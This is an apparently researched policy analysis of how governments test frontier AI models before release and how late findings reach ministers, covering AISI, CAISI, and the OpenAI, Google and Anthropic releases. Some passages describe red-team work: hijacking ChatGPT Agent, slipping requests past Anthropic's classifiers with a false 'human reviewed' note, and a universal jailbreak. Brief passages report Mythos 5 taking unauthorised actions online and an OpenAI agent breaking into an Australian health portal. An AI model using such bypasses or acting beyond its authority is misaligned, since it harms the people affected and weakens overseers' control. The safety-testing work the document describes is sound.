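On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Goldbach (2025) recounts in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* that eight people familiar with the company's testing told the newspaper that the tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources. The eight included OpenAI staff and outside testers.

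Testers spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days with o3 before its planned release, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Windows Central quotes a person with knowledge of the o3 tests who called the hurry reckless and said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities came to light only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), so a test lasting a few days would have missed them.

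The newspaper also reported problems with the tests. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could adapt a model for purposes such as making biological weapons. This requires specially prepared data, further training and outside experts, and OpenAI had apparently done it only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints that it then continued to develop.

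Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It added that no common standard required the further training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's newly updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

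OpenAI did not deny in any of these replies that testers had less time than before. Automation can only partly make up for the lost time, because elicitation and the final write-up still depend on people. But the contrast between months and days is probably overstated. METR had about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, much longer than some other outside testers, and the six months for GPT-4 may cover a whole programme of tests. It is also unclear whether either government institute was among the hurried testers, though OpenAI could have shortened the institutes' time without breaking a published agreement.

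### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and shared it with the British government's AISI only afterwards, a spokesperson told TIME in August. The exact date it was shared isn't public, but any findings came too late to warn ministers before the release.

This took five months to come out. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said Google had not published a safety report for the model because the release was "experimental", meaning a limited release to collect feedback before the proper launch. She said Google had already run its own safety tests. But a few days earlier the company had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, although it had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini.

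Google published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document reporting significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In a parliamentary question of 2 July, the British government was asked whether Google had kept to the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, the minister who replied, said she expected all signatories to keep their commitments and welcomed a safety framework that Google had recently published. She did not assess Gemini 2.5 Pro in her answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

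On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty parliamentarians had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and the number later rose to 63. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with exact dates.

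Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson said its models went through rigorous checks by AISI and others, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Someone who read only that statement would probably have assumed that AISI had tested the model before its release.

The complaint about disclosure is the stronger one. Google had promised in Seoul to explain how governments were involved in its risk assessments, if they were, and for five months it did not. It had made no clear promise to give AISI the model before release, because the companies had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* similarly accuses Google of explicitly breaking the promise on disclosure, but only of violating the spirit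 of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

Whether AISI had the model in time also depends on what counts as the release. Google put out a "preview" version, essentially the same model, on 16 April and planned a final version after that. If either of those was the release, AISI may have had the model in time. But a hacker could use it from March, so the parliamentarians' definition is better for early warning.

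Google had apparently changed its practice by November, since it gave AISI access to Gemini 3 before release. It is unknown whether the letter contributed to this change. The exact testing dates the signatories asked for are still missing.

### Why developers hurry, and why they cooperate

A developer that launches first can win customers before its rivals have anything comparable. People who spoke to the Financial Times attributed OpenAI's shorter tests to this competitive pressure, including from free models such as those from China's DeepSeek. Developers plan launches months in advance and coordinate them with customers and other products, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. A government finding that arrives a week before launch could therefore disrupt many other plans. A security specialist told TechTarget that large companies can absorb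 a launch delay more easily than small ones.

Developers still have good reasons to give governments access to their models. Hersey (2025) reports in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* that AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, told a standards summit on 18 March 2025 that developers submitted their models because they wanted problems pointed out. A week later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving AISI access. Ilott may still have been right about the motive, because developers can also learn about problems from tests after release.

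For example, after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company got help from experts it didn't have to hire, and its customers got a safer product, but nobody in government had advance notice of the flaws. OpenAI adds that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". That may well be true for a developer, but a better test in the month after release is a poor substitute for advance warning when a minister has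 to prepare hospitals for a new model.

Government tests also lend a company credibility. The president of one security company told TechTarget that a business buying AI might take a federal review as a sign that it can trust the product. When the British parliamentarians complained, Google DeepMind cited AISI's checks in its defence. A developer whose model later causes harm could also point out that government experts had examined it. A company can claim much of this credit even when the test was short or late, as long as nobody publishes the dates. These incentives therefore don't reward it for giving the government an extra two weeks.

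The institutes have their own reasons to accommodate developers. The UK AI Security Institute says its work on safeguards is meant to help developers strengthen their systems as well as to inform governments, and it needs developers' goodwill for both. If it complained publicly about a late or hurried test, it might get no access to the next model. This could be one reason Clark's answer about Google was so mild.

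### Releases that changed after a government test

Developers have certainly changed their products because of government tests. There is much less evidence that any of them has moved a launch date.

CAISI and AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Among other weaknesses, they found that a note falsely claiming a human had reviewed a request could get the request past the classifiers. They also developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguards instead of just blocking that method. Anthropic writes that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but doesn't say when it restructured the safeguards, so it may have done so after the launches.

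AISI did similar work for OpenAI. Starting in May 2025, it attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers. AISI spent two to three months on these safeguards before GPT-5's release, far longer than it spent on any model test whose dates are known. OpenAI doesn't say when AISI received GPT-5 itself.

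The companies published these accounts themselves, on the same day in September 2025. Both governments' institutes then recommended them to readers, and NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". Officials knew what they had found and could have objected, so the improvements are probably real, though everyone involved had an interest in describing the work as a success. Neither company mentions postponing a launch. Anthropic's later changes to Claude Fable 5 aren't an example of this either, because it made them after the release and in response to another company's findings. According to The Decoder, the new filter also rejects harmless programming requests more often, so such a change can inconvenience customers.

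The launch of GPT-5.6 is the closest example of a government test changing a release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the release to a small group, the first such request to an American developer before a launch. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke to Altman two days before the preview began. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). After the public launch on 9 July, Altman said the company had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

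Officials clearly changed how OpenAI released the model, but there is only weak evidence that a test result prompted them. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability, which officials could have learned about from OpenAI's briefing. In the remark Axios reported, Altman didn't say what OpenAI changed or whether CAISI's tests were the reason. The further tests may not have delayed the public release, since Altman had told staff beforehand that he hoped for a wider launch a "couple of weeks later", and it came 13 days after the preview began.

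People close to these events also disagree about who controlled the timing. When Axios reported that the government had given OpenAI permission, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release a model. But according to The Decoder, Altman had written in a memo that the government would approve access customer by customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

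OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it might then have faced an order like the one the Commerce Department had issued against Anthropic two weeks earlier. Fear of such an order can't explain all of its cooperation, because Axios' source said the company had begun working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic.

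## Which governments see a model first

American officials influenced which customers got GPT-5.6 first, and by September 2026 they were also trying to influence which governments got early access to models. Britain had the most to lose. In April, according to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release.

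By then the US government had shown that it could cut off its allies. Its export directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to shut off both models, also denied access to cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* identifies them as American. Everyone else had to wait another four days, until the government lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic offered the US government more early access to help end the dispute, according to ITPro.

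### Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.1, which it called one of its most capable models for cybersecurity and biology. It offered the model only to vetted organisations, all in the United States, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. AISI did not get access. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has the same underlying model but stricter safeguards. AISI could use Fable 5.1 with those safeguards on, like any customer.

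The Financial Times broke the story about a week later. A British government source told the newspaper that national security officials feared AISI might no longer get the most advanced models. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the newspaper's report, some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, but the newspaper could not confirm this. Anthropic declined to comment. At the launch, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners in the US and abroad access as soon as possible.

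The British government had anticipated the risk of losing access to the newest models. In August the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government departments, had ordered an urgent assessment of what that loss would mean. In the House of Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

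AISI had not lost access to every American developer's models, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, made this point in a letter to a parliamentary committee, while acknowledging that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that the institute's relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is a narrower claim than access to every major model, and it leaves open who decides beforehand which models represent a jump, since AISI can't tell without access to them.

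### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House did not immediately comment on the record to Reuters or Bloomberg.

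The senior official gave Politico two reasons: the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and the developers were "American companies". The official added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra could still fit that policy, because Astra had also gone through the White House's voluntary review, and American officials may have finished with it before AISI began. If so, the United States may have been testing first for some time, and British officials may have become alarmed only when a model reached partners before their turn to test it.

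It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly connects it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had released on 22 September, while other accounts name only Mythos 5.1 as a model that AISI had missed. Neither company confirmed that it had received a request. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Politico reported that the companies had to choose between withholding models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and risking annoying the White House. AISI could do little to a company that refused it access, but the US government could restrict a company's models, as it had in June.

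The report came at an awkward time for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York on 22 September and was promoting AISI there as a leader in AI safety and regulation. British officials played down the effect of the request. In a statement, the government called Britain a "world leader in AI security" and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. It did not say whether AISI still had access to the companies' unreleased models.

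### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its objection. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Trump's representatives and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither government appears to have published the terms.

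Accounts of the reversal differ from those of the original request in two ways. First, the September reports did not mention Google DeepMind. If the White House had also asked it to withhold models, the company's non-binding promise of "priority technical access" for AISI would have been little protection. Second, and more important for early warning, Politico described a request to hold models until American testers had finished, whereas The Straits Times describes a request not to share them before release. The administration could withdraw the latter request and still expect to test first. AISI would then get models before release, but possibly only days before.

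Butcher also writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The timing fits, but the Financial Times reported only an unconfirmed suspicion, and most accounts describe a request rather than an order.

Events since then support the report, at least for OpenAI. AISI apparently tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release in November, and with the cyber safeguards disabled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. That is more access than a customer would get in a preview. There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic, and it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. AISI's December results on its hardest cyber test cover only OpenAI's models, though the institute plans to test other companies' models too, according to The Jakarta Post.

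### Arguments for and against taking turns

The American official gave the best argument for letting one government test first. If a model can find serious flaws in hospital or power company software, a government will want to start repairs before more people can use the model. But both countries use much of the same software, and once its maker issues a fix, British hospitals can install it too. The head start matters most for work each country has to do itself, such as reconfiguring networks or replacing old machines. Britain has just as much of that work to do, and has less time to do it if it starts second.

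Secrecy is another reason to limit early access, because every additional team could leak information about a model's abilities or an unfixed flaw. AISI is less likely to leak the model itself if it tests the model through the developer's service and never holds the weights. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, excluding British testers leaves open the main route for theft, which is through the companies themselves.

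Testing in turn also means the developer's engineers have to support only one team at a time. The second team can skip work the first has already done, if the first shares its results.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a broader change in how governments treat these models. Once officials present something as an existential threat, they can justify exceptional measures and let a smaller group make decisions with less debate and disclosure than usual. RUSI sees signs of this on both sides of the Atlantic, including in the British institute's move from "safety" to "security". That move makes it harder for Britain to object in principle when a developer's home country looks at a model first, because treating the model as a national security matter gives that country an obvious reason to do so.

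Testing one after the other also deprives both countries of a cross-check. In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cyber test. Anthropic explained that the model's safeguards had been deliberately removed for the test and that it had been given internet access. AISI was well placed to check whether Mythos 5.1 would do the same, but weeks later it did not get that model. In the United States, CAISI has a much smaller budget than AISI and could use a second opinion before release, while the developer can still change the model.

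An unreleased model can also endanger countries other than the developer's own, including allies still waiting for access to it. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal and gained access to files. Australian officials disclosed this on 23 September, the day before Politico's report.

### How many days remain

How much time a second government gets depends on how long the first one takes. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days before trusted partners get a model. Suppose a developer gives the full 30 days and AISI can start only when the US government has finished. AISI would have 15 days before partners get the model if the US government took half the period, and none if it took all of it.

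AISI estimates that its lightest round of tests takes one to two weeks. If British ministers hear the result as soon as it is ready, their notice is the time left for AISI minus those 7 to 14 days. The table also shows a shorter period of 10 days, and its figures apply only if AISI can keep testing after partners get the model. The last column adds a public release 13 days later, the same gap as in the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol.

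| Period before partner release | Used by the first government | Left for the second | Second government's notice before partner release | Notice before public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None; both test at once | 30 days | 16 to 23 days | 29 to 36 days |
| 30 days | Half | 15 days | 1 to 8 days | 14 to 21 days |
| 30 days | All | 0 days | None; 7 to 14 days late | From 1 day late to 6 days' notice |
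| 10 days | None; both test at once | 10 days | From 4 days late to 3 days' notice | 9 to 16 days |
| 10 days | Half | 5 days | None; 2 to 9 days late | 4 to 11 days |
| 10 days | All | 0 days | None; 7 to 14 days late | From 1 day late to 6 days' notice |

Governments can tolerably take turns testing a model if the testing period is long and the first government finishes promptly. If the period is short, the second government cannot finish testing before partners get the model, even if the first uses only half the time. The known government tests were closer to the 10-day case, and several were shorter than that. The second government benefits a great deal if partners have the model for a long time before the public does, but only against harms that begin with public release.

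The two governments could avoid most of this loss by testing at the same time, as they may have done with Claude Opus 4.5. If the United States insisted on going first, it could agree to finish by a set date or share its preliminary findings with AISI while still testing. The two governments' 2024 memorandum provides for sharing information but sets no such deadline.

### Governments that depend on others' findings

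Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to AISI, according to The Star. None of them had access to Mythos Preview in April, and it is unclear whether any has received an unreleased American model since. There is no evidence that Japan or Canada has had early access. Australia opened its AI security centre this year and has a non-binding memorandum with Anthropic.

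The European Union is in a similar position, although it has an AI law and an AI Office in the European Commission to help enforce it. Drawing on Politico's reporting, the law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the EU was largely left out of discussions about Mythos in the spring and that it was unclear whether the AI Office had access. CMS also doubts whether the law would apply if a developer blocked its model in Europe but someone elsewhere used it to hack European systems. After the American export ban in June, the Commission said that security was a common concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners.

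These governments can still learn from a country that has access. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work on Mythos, and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Britain also planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at a meeting of the institutes in July, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Better methods would help the other institutes test models they already have, but wouldn't give them earlier access to new ones.

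How much warning other governments get from AISI depends on what it shares and when. It published its findings on Mythos Preview while the public still had no access, but its report on GPT-6.2 Astra followed the public release, too late to give governments relying on it advance notice. AISI may brief some allies privately before it publishes, but it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. If AISI doesn't get access to a model, as with Mythos 5.1, it has no findings of its own to share.

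## How test results reach ministers, and whether they arrive before release

In Britain and the United States, officials check each test result, decide how much of it to pass on to ministers and arrange a briefing. These steps leave less time before the model is released. Neither government appears to have published a rule on who must tell a minister about a dangerous finding, or how soon.

### The British route

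AISI is part of DSIT, so test results formally go from the test team to the institute's director, then through the department to its ministers. In May 2026, according to The Star, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on AI. She could have taken an urgent finding straight to Downing Street. It is unclear whether she kept that role under Andy Burnham.

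Findings also go to the security agencies, which work with AISI to identify and prepare for new threats. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in May, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises British organisations on defending their networks. A bank or hospital may benefit more if the NCSC hears of a finding early than if a minister does, because the NCSC writes the advice that their technicians follow.

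The government has confirmed that it acted on findings before a release, but has not said when it received them. In June, a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable had been used to "identify risks in advance". In the opening answer, the minister did not say what the risks were, who was told about them or how many days before release they were told.

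In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to its request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members would be away. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had to write to the government to ask how confident it was in developers' own pre-deployment tests. These difficulties make it harder for Parliament to find out how long ministers wait for test results, though they don't show that ministers wait as long as Members of Parliament (MPs) do.

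The published British memoranda do not restrict what AISI may tell a minister, but separate secrecy agreements might, and any that exist are private. AISI shares some unpublished research with certain government agencies and companies, so its terms must allow some findings to circulate within government. A developer might still have the right to read a report first, or to limit how many officials see technical details. Either could delay a briefing by days.

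### The American route

CAISI formally reports its findings through NIST to the commerce secretary. Experts from other agencies can learn of them earlier through the TRAINS Taskforce. Assessments under the June 2026 executive order start instead with the NSA, whose director consults White House officials.

The NSA director can also decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers, according to US senator Budd (2026) in *CAISI Letter*. A classified finding could therefore reach the White House before it reaches the company that could fix the model. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, provide for feedback to the developer.

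In November, two former officials described a third route in an Associated Press report carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación. They said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. A direct line could save days, because findings would no longer pass through two layers of the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

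Informal routes depend heavily on who holds which job, and CAISI's leadership has changed often. In April 2026 the administration pushed out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. President Trump has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear whether the force now receives test results too, or who would brief the president if the NSA and CAISI disagreed about a model.

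### The restrictions on CAISI

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the executive order. The article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but praised Cairncross and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

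The administration has not published any written instruction, but other evidence supports parts of the story. The newspaper's sources also said the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) had already noted on 21 May that the announcement was missing from the Commerce Department's website. Budd's letter of 26 June, which asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, adds less because it cites the newspaper's report as its source. By November the Associated Press was also reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing. The end of the reports is therefore well established, but the account of who stopped them, and why, rests on anonymous officials.

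The halt was supposed to last until the order was implemented. The agencies finished the order's testing framework around the start of August, but three months later CAISI had still not resumed publishing. A struggle over who controls testing may explain the delay. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo published in the same week as the order mentioned security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats.

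CAISI kept testing models and coordinating with other agencies, so the halt need not have delayed warnings to cabinet secretaries. It hurt people who get no private briefings, such as the managers of a small water company. Budd pointed out that CAISI's published work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had alerted businesses to security weaknesses in its models. There is a case for secrecy when a report would reveal an unrepaired flaw or what the NSA knows about an adversary's methods, but the case is weaker for general statements of what a model can do, which AISI has published without giving attackers anything to copy.

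The White House got OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, and CAISI's tests came after that request. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that American testing has little influence on real outcomes. The restricted launch shows that this is too strong if it means the government as a whole, but it isn't evidence that CAISI's tests had influence.

### How much notice is left

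An example shows how quickly these steps use up a testing window. The numbers are illustrative, not taken from a real case. Suppose that AISI gets a model 10 days before its public release, spends 7 days testing it, and needs another 2 days to clear the findings and brief a minister. Then

notice = 10 − (7 + 2) = 1 day.

With a 30-day window and the same work, the minister would have 21 days to act. But testers given 30 days would probably use more of them. If they tested for three weeks, the minister would learn more about the model but have only 30 − (21 + 2) = 7 days to act.

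An early report can help more than a longer window. Suppose testers with the 10-day window see the model break into a difficult network on day 2, and officials take one day to check this and tell the minister. The minister then has 7 days' notice, the same as in a 30-day window with three weeks of testing. An early finding is more likely to need correction, so the minister would have to limit the first response to steps that are easy to reverse.

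The table compares these periods with the time various responses might take. The response times are also assumptions and would differ greatly between organisations.

| Response | Assumed time | With 1 day's notice | With 7 days | With 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for a delay or stronger safeguards | 1 hour | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Warn operators of critical infrastructure through existing contacts | 1 day | Just possible | Possible | Possible |
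| Install an available security update across a group of hospitals | 2 weeks | Too late | Too late | Possible |
| Write, test and distribute a fix for a newly found flaw | 6 weeks | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Replace equipment that no longer gets updates | 1 year or more | Too late | Too late | Too late |

One day is enough to send a warning but leaves the people who receive it almost no time to act. Three weeks is enough to install existing updates. Neither is enough to repair undiscovered flaws, so for those the government would need the developer to give the model to software companies well before releasing it to the public.

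The two days for clearance can take up all the time between the end of testing and a model's release. AISI finished testing Claude Opus 4.5 around Thursday 20 November 2025, and Anthropic released it the following Monday. If clearing the results and briefing the minister had taken two working days, the minister would have heard on the day of the release. If officials had worked on Saturday, they could have given the minister about two days' notice, most of it over the weekend.

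### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a government testing a model before any public release. The documentation still doesn't give the day AISI got access or the day a minister first heard the result, which are the two most important dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version internally |
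| Several weeks before 7 April | Many partner organisations start using the model |
| Before 7 April, exact dates unknown | Government organisations test the model |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and withholds it from the public |
| 13 April | AISI publishes its findings and advice |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces that it is extending access to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public |

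Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the date internal use began and confirms that government organisations tested the model, but does not name them. The plural suggests that AISI was not the only one, and The Star's description of AISI as the only non-American government body with access suggests that an American agency had access too. But neither source establishes that CAISI tested the model.

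The card summarises tests by unnamed outsiders in which the model became the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, but failed on another simulation involving industrial equipment. AISI published the same two results six days later, so it was probably the unnamed tester. If so, it had finished much of its work and shared the findings with Anthropic by 7 April, and could have told ministers by then too.

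Ministers may also have heard from Anthropic first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the partner programme, mentioned "ongoing discussions" with American officials about the model's abilities in attack and defence. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that briefings for both governments accompanied the announcement. A developer's briefing can be quicker than a test, but a government that can't test the model has to rely on what the company says. Germany's cybersecurity agency was in that position in April. It had learned something about how the model worked from talking to Anthropic but had no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

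In Britain, Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI had recently tested Mythos and had already acted on its findings, according to The Decoder. He evidently knew of the results by the time of the report, but it isn't clear what the action was or whether it began before 7 April.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. It also completed the company network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute therefore told organisations to get the basics right by installing security updates regularly, controlling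 who has access, configuring systems securely and keeping comprehensive logs. It also directed them to Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's scheme for protection against common attacks.

So British businesses had public advice six days after the announcement. It is less clear how particular industries were warned. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Governments, One AI Model* contrasts a British "public emergency advisory" with a private briefing in the United States that led to no public warning. This is weak evidence, because it still uses AISI's old name and qualifies its account of the institute's findings with "reportedly". If the contrast is accurate, a British utility could have read its government's warning, while an American utility had to rely on officials choosing to contact it.

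Banks seem to have had more attention than utilities. British officials negotiated with Anthropic over supervised early access for British companies, especially in financial services, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). The partners that Anthropic named at the launch included the American bank JPMorganChase but no power or water company, though Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Utilities can benefit without using the model if their suppliers fix the software they run, but they still have to install the fixes.

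AISI's findings were public 57 days before general users got a model of the same class, Fable 5. That is much longer than any known testing window, but nobody could have counted on it, because Anthropic hadn't announced a release date. Most of the time came from Anthropic's decision to hold the model back, and it would have been available even if AISI had tested more slowly. But a minister who first heard on 7 April did so several weeks after partners had begun using the model, and six weeks after Anthropic's own staff had.

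The time was useful but short compared with the work required. By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, about 200 each, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Someone then has to write a fix for each flaw, test it and get users to install it. Anthropic expected that defending the world's computer systems could take years.

Software companies needed private briefings with the exact details of each flaw, which would have been dangerous to publish. Hospital managers needed only a public warning that attacks were about to become easier. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the confidential details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals them, anyone can check that they match it and that the company had them on 7 April. A government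 could record its private briefings in the same way. Outsiders could later check how much notice a minister had received, without anyone revealing the finding too early.

### The December 2026 security advice

The next major British warning came much later relative to the release of the models it concerned. On 1 December AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, which both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved, and the NCSC published accompanying advice. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been out for 89 days, counting from its first release to selected customers, and GPT-6.2 Astra for about two weeks.

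Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. Like AISI, he cautioned that the test did not show how the models would perform against a capable security team.

Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security. He said they should fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, watch continuously for signs of intrusion, and keep tested backups. They should also replace or disconnect any internet-connected systems that nobody can update or monitor, and until then assume that attackers may already be inside. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Haigh acknowledged none of this advice was new, but said it had become more urgent to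 follow it.

An organisation that could repair weaknesses within hours would benefit greatly from even one day's notice, if a fix existed. Many organisations need longer. A hospital, for example, may have to test an update on its medical equipment and then find a time to switch the equipment off. The December advice would have been far more useful to such organisations in August.

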